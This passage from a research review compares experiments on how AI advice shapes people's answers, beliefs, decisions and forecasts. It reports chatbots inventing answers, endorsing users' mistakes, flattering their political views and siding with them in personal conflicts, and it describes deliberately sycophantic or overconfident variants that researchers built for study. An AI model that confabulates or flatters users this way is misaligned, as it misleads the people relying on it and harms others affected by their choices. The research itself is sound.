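Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found a much larger rise. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always invent an answer. Participants could always decline to answer.

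With no money at stake, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1% and 6% with it. The rate fell both when people had to request the advice and when it appeared automatically. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, 9.2% against 27.5%, so the advice must have led some people to wrong answers on questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people who were offered no bonus rated theirs at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Those without AI had judged themselves well, since they got 28% right, but those with AI got 10% right.

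Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so that they answer when they would otherwise have judged that they knew too little. But people may have kept the same threshold and simply believed the AI. In some groups, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing, so it paid to answer whenever participants thought they were more likely right than wrong. Average confidence in these groups was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, so someone with typical confidence should have declined without AI and answered with it. To show that the threshold itself had moved, Marcoccia and colleagues would need to find that AI users declined less often than equally unsure people without AI.

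### Whether money and feedback help

Paying for accuracy made people a little more careful with the AI. In the two experiments where participants had to request advice, those offered a bonus asked for it on an average of 4.9 and 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for those without one. Across the three experiments with bonuses, accuracy with AI rose by five to seven points. "I don't know" answers barely changed in the first of these experiments and rose from 1 or 2% to 7 or 8% in the others, still far below the roughly 40% among participants who were offered a bonus but had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of bonuses on how often people answered "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three. They didn't record whether people looked up the answers elsewhere, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from web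 searches.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined a bonus of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer with immediate feedback on every question. With the bonus and feedback, people who opened the chat rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% otherwise. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. This is less clear from the table above, because people with a bonus and feedback also did much better without AI. Compared with that higher baseline, wrong advice lowered their scores by 18.7 points, versus 11.7 for people without the bonus, and right advice raised their scores by only 16.8 points, versus 26.1. People who try harder get more answers right on their own, so wrong advice can lower their scores more. These comparisons are rough, since each person answered only one question without AI, but they suggest that rejecting wrong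 advice more often doesn't necessarily reduce the harm it does.

That experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied feedback without paying for accuracy. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Over the first four conversations the advisor built up a record of being right or wrong, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. Because the researchers had recorded participants' first answers, they could count how often participants actually changed them.

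In the third of their four experiments, 420 students discussed as their fifth question the one they had got right with the most confidence. The advisor, a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, therefore argued for a wrong answer. Some participants saw only a one-line hint in place of a conversation. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer:

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
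|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people learned to follow the helpful chatbot more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed a chatbot that had always been wrong at least as often as one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Feedback on the helpful chatbot's good record also made people more vulnerable to its first mistake, and 67% of them followed that bad advice.

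The chatbot was even more persuasive when people were unsure of their answers. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answers to the fifth question. With feedback, 95% accepted the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, and 61% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Persuasion doesn't account for all of these changes, because people who are nearly guessing may change their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate from participants' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment, but only about 3% in the third.

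Yaniv and Kleinberger's judges had been able to tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that the form of the answers explains the difference. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked for the dates of historical events, and an advisor who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable. A choice between two answers reveals much less about the advisor, and a chatbot can make an implausible answer sound plausible with a fluent argument. If this explanation is right, people may fail to notice a bad advisor only when the questions offer few clues. Everyday questions vary a great deal in how many clues they offer and in how soon people find out whether the advice was right.

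The fourth experiment compared a chatbot running on GPT-5 with human advisors, and everyone received feedback. Participants ended up with the chatbot's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time, counting conversations in which the advisor agreed with them from the start. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%. A good record helped only the chatbot. On the fifth question, participants accepted the chatbot's answer 90% of the time if the chatbot had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

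These human advisors were other participants, who had no special knowledge and often had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One insisted that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment compared a chatbot with amateurs, so we can't infer that people would trust a chatbot more than a doctor or an accountant.

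### When the error starts with the user

The researchers in these experiments decided when the AI would be wrong, whereas a sycophantic assistant is wrong when its user is. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant of this kind in *Invisible Saboteurs*, with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair a badly built prediction model with a chatbot's help, and then worked on a different model with another chatbot. One chatbot tended to endorse the student's mistaken ideas about the fault, and the other tended to correct them.

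Students achieved an average of 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the more sycophantic one. The latter result was not distinguishable from no improvement. Students asked the two chatbots similar numbers of misconceived questions and relied on them to a similar extent, but they spent more of their time acting on bad advice with the more sycophantic one. Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. One explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

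This task is much closer to real work than a trick question, and the students could run the code and see how well the model performed. Running the code gives a programmer limited protection, because a disappointing score doesn't show which idea was wrong. The sample was small, but every student used both chatbots, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = .003).

The size of the difference reflects two design choices. Both chatbots received a list of the student's misconceptions from another AI model that had seen the solutions, so the less sycophantic one was probably better at correcting mistakes than an ordinary assistant would be. Bo and colleagues also asked students to write down their theories first and encouraged them to start from these. In pilot tests, people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", and the two chatbots behaved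 alike. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot was worse than no AI.

### What planted errors can show

Researchers plant errors in AI advice because natural ones are too rare to study without collecting many more answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 238 people with AI access each answered seven questions, for a total of 1,666 answers. If the AI had been wrong 1% of the time, about 17 of those answers would have involved an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI mistakes, lists similar studies in which researchers supplied false maze directions or incorrect nutrition advice.

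A planted error shows how people respond to an error. To work out an assistant's overall effect, one also needs to know how often it makes errors and how much it helps when it is right:

overall effect = error rate × harm + accuracy rate × benefit.

With an error rate of *e* and Shaw and Nave's rounded figures, this gives

overall effect = *e* × (−15) + (1 − *e*) × 25 = 25 − 40*e*.

The effect is zero when *e* is 25/40, or 62.5%. In the experiment, half of the AI's answers were sabotaged (*e* = 50%), yet access to it still raised accuracy by about five points. At 4%, ChatGPT-4's error rate on the reflection questions in 2023, the gain would be 23 points. The same calculation can't be done for the film questions, because Marcoccia and colleagues measured a harm of about 18 points but no benefit. They had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong, which made it almost certain that access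 would lower accuracy, so the fall is not evidence about whether assistants lower accuracy in general. The leading models they checked got most of the film questions right.

The calculation assumes that the AI's error rate doesn't change how people respond to its right and wrong answers, but it probably does. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people who get feedback will follow a reliable assistant more and an unreliable one less, so each error does more harm when errors are rare. At the extreme, someone who always copies the AI is as accurate as the AI. Copying therefore improves the accuracy of people who would get 45.8% right alone as long as the AI is wrong less than 54.2% of the time. The break-even point also depends on effort. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, it was about 69% for people who got neither a bonus nor feedback and about 47% for people who got both.

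The effect of AI advice also depends on which questions the AI gets wrong. Shaw and Nave spread errors evenly over their puzzles, whereas a deployed assistant is more likely to fail on obscure questions, which users know little about. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and estimate that people who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 points easier to persuade of a truth than of a falsehood. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. An assistant whose few errors occur where its users are least sure could therefore do more harm per error than one that errs at random.

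The AI's error rate can reverse a conclusion about overconfidence. If we read confidence as the share of answers people expected to have right, Shaw and Nave's participants overestimated themselves by about 20 percentage points without AI and 26 points with it, so AI access seems to have made them more overconfident. If the AI had been wrong 4% of the time, and people had responded to it the same way and with the same 77% confidence, they would have got about 69% of the questions right and overestimated themselves by only 8 points. Under those assumptions, AI access makes people more overconfident only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time.

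## Experiments on beliefs and decisions

Shaw and Nave's puzzles had correct answers, so it was clear when a chatbot had misled someone. But many questions people discuss with chatbots have no known correct answer, such as how likely a business is to fail, whether immigration is too high, or whether they owe a sister an apology. Researchers can measure how a conversation with an AI shifts such beliefs and decisions, but they must then determine whether the shift was a mistake.

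### Measuring a change of belief

Mistakes are easy to define in a belief-updating task. The researcher tells participants how likely something is (the prior), shows them a piece of evidence of known reliability (the signal), and asks how likely they now think it is (the posterior). Bayes' theorem gives the correct posterior, and researchers measure how far each person's answer is from it.

Suppose 30 of every 100 parcels contain glass, and a scanner is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is glass inside. The scanner flags a parcel. Out of 100 parcels, it would correctly flag 24 of the 30 with glass and wrongly flag 14 of the 70 without, so the chance that a flagged parcel contains glass is

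24 / (24 + 14) = 63%.

Someone who answers 40% has moved too little from the prior, and someone who answers 80% has ignored it. Conlon and Schwardmann include this type of task and pay participants $3 for coming within five percentage points of the Bayesian answer.

The correct answer changes if the signal passes through a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. Suppose the user says they suspect glass. If the chatbot always agrees, its reply gives no information about the parcel, and the correct answer stays at 30%. If it reports the scan honestly half the time and simply agrees the other half, it will confirm glass for 90% of the parcels that contain it and 60% of those that don't. The correct answer is then 27 / (27 + 42), or 39%. A user who mistakes the reply for an ordinary scan will still answer 63%, even if they apply Bayes' theorem correctly. A user who accounts for the chatbot's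 tendency to agree can still learn from the reply, because it raises the probability of glass from 30% to 39%.

Opinions about politics or a quarrel have no stated prior and no signal of known reliability, so there is no correct posterior to compare them with. Researchers instead ask people to rate an opinion before and after a conversation with an AI. If the study includes a randomly assigned comparison group, the ratings show how far the AI moved people, but not whether they should have moved. Someone whose support for gun control rises from 70 to 75 out of 100 may have heard a good argument or only one side of the issue. The ratings also partly reflect values, which evidence can't settle.

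### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used before-and-after ratings in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the procedure in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, a second with a version instructed to validate their views, and a third with a version instructed to question them. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats, to account for any change caused by chatting with an AI or answering the same question twice.

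Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Rathje and colleagues had expected the ordinary chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

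The second experiment moved to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with GPT-5 as the chatbot. The third, which also used Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that agreed with people left them with more extreme attitudes than chatbots that disagreed, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results fit Batista and Griffiths's theory that selected evidence can mislead people without any flattery.

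Participants rated the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Someone who thinks a source is unbiased has no reason to discount what it reports, so participants seem to have been closer to the 63% answer in the parcel example than to the 39% answer. That makes their rise in certainty look like a mistake, though the ratings alone can't prove it. Another result is better evidence of error. People who talked to sycophantic chatbots also became more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a brief political chat gives hardly any evidence about those traits.

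### Personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

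Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the endorsing AI than with the disapproving one:

| | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
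| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person. Of those who had the disapproving AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had the endorsing one. Writing a letter for researchers is closer to an action than giving a rating is, though it isn't the same as sending one.

A warm, human-like style did not significantly change these effects, and neither did telling people that a human had written the advice. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, people rated the endorsing replies as better, trusted their source more, and considered the two kinds of AI equally objective. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be why people were less willing to make up with them.

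None of the three experiments had a group without AI advice or with a neutral AI, so each reported difference combines any effect of the endorsing AI with any opposite effect of the disapproving AI. Dividing each difference by the percentage change that Cheng and colleagues report gives the averages behind it. With the endorsing AI, people's average rating of how right they were was between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments. With the disapproving AI, it was about 3.3 and 3.6 for the imagined conflicts and 4.2 in the live chat about people's own conflicts. If people in the live chat would have rated themselves 5.2 without any conversation, the whole difference came from the disapproving AI lowering their ratings. If they would have rated themselves 4.2, it came from the endorsing AI raising them.

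Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. This is a reasonable concern about neutral chatbots, but the study could still have included a group with no chatbot. They also suggest that uncritical affirmation presented as neutral may leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice, but testing that would require a comparison with people who received no advice.

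It is also unclear who was right in the live chats, because they concerned real conflicts that no forum had judged. For the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides at least a rough standard, and the endorsing AI left people's judgments further from it. In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly so that people's beliefs could change and partly to avoid distress. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and the disapproving chatbot may have made them too ready to apologise.

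### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether AI advice distorts decisions on average, not only in cases chosen because they look dangerous. They took 30 tasks from an earlier economics study by other researchers, so they could not pick tasks that would produce a particular result. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific. The sample resembled the population in gender and race, but was younger and better educated. Each person completed ten tasks, and the median participant took an hour.

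In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but it had a 10% chance of getting lost on the way. Other tasks asked them to estimate a tax bill, divide money between savings and an investment fund, play a prisoner's dilemma, or judge a policy that raised incomes but caused inflation. Most tasks involved real money, though some, such as the inflation question, were hypothetical.

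After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. They were then randomly assigned to make their final choice straight away, talk to a baseline chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Everyone experienced all three conditions, in different tasks. The conversations lasted between two and a half and four minutes and began with an editable, pre-written message stating the participant's leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o with instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

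The baseline chatbot was sycophantic too. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up across the tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 record which ones each chatbot raised. Human raters checked a sample and largely agreed with its records. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the user's leaning than when it opposed it. On average, 62% of the arguments in a conversation with the baseline chatbot were supportive, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

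To measure polarisation of choices, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned "up" (for instance, towards sending more) with those who leaned "down". Without AI, the final choices of these two groups were 1.03 SD apart. The effect of a chatbot on this gap is

change in polarisation = change among people leaning up − change among people leaning down.

The baseline chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 SD and raised the choices of people leaning down by 0.103 SD. This narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 0.22 SD, or roughly a fifth, even though the chatbot had mostly given people arguments for what they already wanted to do. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap changed by −0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy cancelled nearly all of the depolarisation, but it didn't push people further apart than they would have been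 without AI.

The baseline estimate was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks and significantly so in ten, using a lenient threshold that about three of the 30 would cross by chance alone. Only one task, which asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a significant increase in polarisation at the same threshold. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

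Three of the tasks offered only two options, which inflates the main estimate of depolarisation. Someone who would have chosen "yes" anyway can only switch to "no", so random wavering brings the two groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with people's stated certainty, the average depolarisation fell from 0.21 to 0.13 SD in otherwise similar analyses, but remained clearly different from zero.

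They attribute the depolarisation to useful information. A person who leans towards an investment has probably overlooked some of the reasons against it, so one new objection may influence them more than two familiar reasons in favour. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 SD smaller after talking to the baseline chatbot than without AI, which would be hard to explain if the chatbot had only added noise. Extra time to think can't explain the depolarisation either, because people also spent several minutes with the more sycophantic chatbot and their choices hardly converged.

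### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to predict the results. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming that it was, 82.3% expected it to polarise choices, and only 10% expected depolarisation as large as the experiment found. Economists and computer scientists made similar predictions, as did junior and senior researchers.

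Even among the experts who predicted depolarisation, about three quarters thought that sycophancy would cause it by backfiring, perhaps because obvious flattery would make people reconsider. In fact, more sycophancy led to less depolarisation. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that the sycophantic chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that its sycophancy would reduce this effect.

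The experts surveyed had read short descriptions of all 30 tasks and still expected harm, which answers the possible criticism that everyone knew these tasks were harmless. The survey didn't cover political or personal conversations, so it doesn't show that experts are equally wrong about those.

### Companies, users and habits

An average from one experiment could be misleading if the chatbots people actually use are more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one. Among models released since 2024, newer ones were only slightly more sycophantic, and that trend could be due to chance. The comparison covers models available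 by spring 2026 and only their first replies, so it can't show whether a model becomes more agreeable as a conversation goes on.

Companies might also make their models more sycophantic if users wanted that. In the experiment, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against a strong demand for more flattery.

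This seems to contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues and of Rathje and colleagues, whose participants preferred the sycophantic AI. But those participants were, in effect, comparing it with an AI that disapproved of them or argued with them. People may like some agreement without wanting as much as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found roughly the level users like best. If so, competition won't push sycophancy much higher, but it gives companies no reason to reduce it either.

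Participants weren't more likely to choose AI for the tasks in which it polarised them more, which eases the worry that people turn to it for exactly the decisions it distorts most. Before each of the first nine tasks, they could say whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with a chatbot, and for 1% of participants one such choice took effect. They mostly wanted help with complex problems and problems that had a correct answer, and were less keen to discuss moral ones.

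People who used AI at least weekly were depolarised more than those who used it less often (p = 0.02). This is some reassurance about experienced users, but Conlon and Schwardmann can't say much about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night, because "at least weekly" also includes people who use AI only once a week.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | Comparison group | Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot made to agree |
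|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | AI chat about pets | Political attitudes | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme by 2.68 points |
| Cheng and colleagues (live chat) | AI that disapproved | Feeling in the right, 1 to 7 | Not tested separately | Higher by 1.04 points |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | Gap between choices | Smaller by 0.22 SD | No significant change |

Much of the conflict between results comes from the choice of comparison group. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic of their two chatbots widened the gap between people's choices by 0.18 SD relative to the other. Without a no-AI group, their experiment would have shown only this increase. Comparison with that group showed that even the more sycophantic chatbot left people no further apart than they would have been on their own.

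All three studies therefore support the claim that more sycophancy moves people towards the side they already favour, relative to less sycophancy, but not the claim that an ordinary chatbot does so relative to no chatbot. Of the two experiments that tested something close to the second claim, one found no significant effect and the other found an effect in the opposite direction. Cheng and colleagues' endorsing chatbot could stand in for an ordinary one, since it approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, but their study doesn't show what people would have thought without a chatbot.

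"Sycophantic" also means different things in different experiments. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several meanings from earlier work, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a conflict, and supporting their political views. It compares an actively affirming AI with an impartial one, because affirming and challenging people may each have their own effects. Comparing an agreeing AI with a disagreeing one would combine the two.

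The effects differ in size partly because some researchers compared more sharply contrasting AIs than others. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving AI with a disapproving one. In live chat, this changed ratings of being in the right by about 0.6 SD, based on the SD of roughly 1.6 points that their confidence intervals imply, and willingness to repair by about 0.26 SD. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot already mostly agreed with people, and replacing it with a more sycophantic one moved each side only about 0.09 SD towards its initial leaning.

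### One-sided information

The studies agree more closely on what makes sycophancy harmful. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, but validation alone did not. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted a chatbot's effect on choices better than its agreement or flattery did, with flattery the weakest predictor. This agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, given how much the studies' main findings differ.

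This suggests that a chatbot's effect depends on how many new reasons against a person's view it gives despite its tendency to agree. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% changed the effect on polarisation from −0.22 to −0.03 SD. If this trend continued linearly, polarisation would exceed its no-AI level once the share passed about 80%, and a chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would increase polarisation by around 0.2 SD. Neither chatbot was that one-sided on average, so this is a guess. But it would explain why a chatbot told to validate people's politics made them more extreme, while an ordinary one, which probably mentioned some arguments on the other side, had no clear effect.

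It would also explain why consulting a chatbot about a quarrel may be more dangerous than consulting it about a tax calculation. A chatbot can provide tax information that the user lacks, but its only information about the quarrel is the user's account. Its replies can still raise the question of how things looked to the other person, though the endorsing AI in Cheng and colleagues' study seldom did this. If an ordinary assistant does it more often, the study's result probably overstates the harm. If it doesn't, the average over 30 economic tasks is little reassurance about harm to the other person in a quarrel, who may be waiting for an apology.

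### Whether economic choices can settle the matter

Critics of Conlon and Schwardmann can say that worries about AI's effect on people's judgment aren't about lotteries and savings. The participants had formed their leanings moments earlier, about problems they had never seen, and had no reputation to defend. Such leanings are easy to change. A belief that someone has held for twenty years, or that excuses how they treated a friend, may respond differently to a supportive chatbot. Testing many tasks doesn't resolve this objection, because an average over 30 kinds of decision can't show what happens with a kind that wasn't tested.

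Ordinary use of AI also differs from a random sample of economic tasks. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved, possibly in politics and personal conflict.

The tasks did include some moral choices with real money at stake, and the chatbot depolarised those as well. The ready-made opening messages also told the chatbot which way each person was leaning, which most people don't do with every question, so it had ample opportunity to be sycophantic. The political evidence also counts less against the tasks than the objection assumes, since the ordinary chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' experiment didn't significantly increase extremity even on gun control. Researchers have also used chatbots to reduce belief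 in conspiracy theories, so counterarguments from an AI can weaken long-held beliefs.

A more serious problem is that depolarisation isn't always an improvement. People who want to give more to strangers and those who want to give less may both be choosing correctly for themselves. A chatbot that nudged everyone towards the middle would score well on this measure while making both groups' choices worse. For tasks with a correct answer, the gain in accuracy rules out this possibility. For the others, Conlon and Schwardmann infer that decisions improved because people's certainty that they had made the best choice rose by 0.12 SD.

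That inference is weak, because other researchers count increased certainty as a harm of sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's own data, the more sycophantic chatbot raised users' certainty more than the baseline chatbot did, but in tasks with a correct answer it reduced their errors less, although that difference wasn't always significant. Users who judged the two chatbots by how sure they felt afterwards would probably have picked the worse one, so certainty can't serve as a measure of quality.

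Beliefs and choices also moved differently in this experiment. The baseline chatbot brought final choices closer together but had no significant effect on the gap in people's confidence that their initial direction was right (−0.05 SD, p = 0.18). After hearing a counterargument, someone might send the stranger $1.80 instead of $2.20 and still be just as sure that the right amount is above $1.50. Researchers could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about the same conversation, depending on whether they measured choices or confidence.

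The most useful next experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could repeat Cheng and colleagues' live chat about a real conflict, let some people discuss it with an ordinary assistant, and have others go straight to the questions. If everyone rated before and after how right they thought they were, the results would show whether the assistant made people more convinced they were right or only failed to make them less convinced.

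## Forecasting experiments

Forecasting is probably the laboratory task closest to real judgment. A shop owner ordering stock for Christmas is in much the same position as a volunteer in a forecasting experiment, except that the shop owner chose the question and will lose money if the forecast is wrong. The questions are about the world, so people can draw on what they already know. Nobody knows the answers at the time, so an AI can't have memorised them, and researchers don't need to plant errors because the AI will make some anyway. Researchers can score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, which takes a few weeks for a question about next month's oil price. Some everyday judgments can't be checked this way. For example, someone who comes away from a chatbot surer that they treated their sister fairly may never find out whether they were right.

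### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually use the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)².

Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday, 30% on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday, and it rains only on Monday. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, which average 0.16. A lower average is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

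Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes rain has a 70% chance and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they report 90% to sound decisive, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. A single result is still weak evidence of anyone's skill, since well-calibrated 90% forecasts are wrong one time in ten.

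When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, researchers can measure error as the distance between the forecast and the true value. Dividing that distance by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question lets researchers compare questions with different units, such as roubles and numbers of refugees.

### A good and a bad assistant in 2023

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts that 991 people made on 21 November 2023. The six questions asked for figures from the end of December, including an American stock index, the number of refugees and migrants arriving across the Mediterranean that month, and the rouble's exchange rate. Participants earned $5 and could win a $100 prize for accuracy.

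Two groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo. One group's version had instructions to reason like a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record), while the other's had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A third group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

The journal version, which Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2025, reports that both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the weak model. The larger gain came from the assistant designed to be bad, although the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = .391). One question had a lot to do with this:

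| Average error | Weak model | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Bitcoin question | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Other five questions | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, the number of calculations its computers perform each second. Some people seem to have given bitcoin's price in dollars instead, which was far too low. When asked directly, the bad assistant forecast too high on all six questions, and its users' median forecast on the bitcoin question was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups. Its high forecasts therefore helped on this question, the only one where many people guessed far too low. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

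Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they tried this exclusion only after seeing the data. It looks reasonable, since the question mostly tested whether people knew what a hash rate was. But if one question can decide which assistant looks better, six questions were too few, even with 991 people answering them.

The gains were also measured against people using a weak chatbot, not people working alone. Schoenegger and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot because they worried that people without one would rush. Consulting a chatbot that didn't give forecasts may have distracted people, which would make the two GPT-4 assistants look better than they were, or it may have made people think harder, which would make the assistants look worse than they were. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better with no AI, though they think this unlikely. The control model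 was less capable and also didn't give numbers, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

The bad assistant's own forecasts were less accurate than the good assistant's on all six questions, yet its users were more accurate than the good assistant's users on three of them. This suggests that people didn't simply copy the assistants. When asked directly for the number of commercial flights on 31 December, the bad assistant overestimated by 46%, but its users had the smallest errors of any group. An AI's accuracy when working alone is therefore an unreliable guide to the accuracy of the people it advises.

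### Share prices and paid persuaders

In one experiment, nearly 300 managers and executives saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share prices and privately forecast the price a month ahead. They were then randomly assigned to either talk to colleagues or consult ChatGPT, and revised their forecasts (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, report that the ChatGPT users became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

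These were experienced people answering a real question, but it concerned only one company. If Nvidia's price had risen faster, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The optimism itself may not have been a fluke. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent trends too far when they forecast short-term returns, and that their forecasts are too optimistic. Nvidia's price had just risen sharply, so forecasts for it would show this fault. The result may well hold for other fashionable shares, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of refugee numbers.

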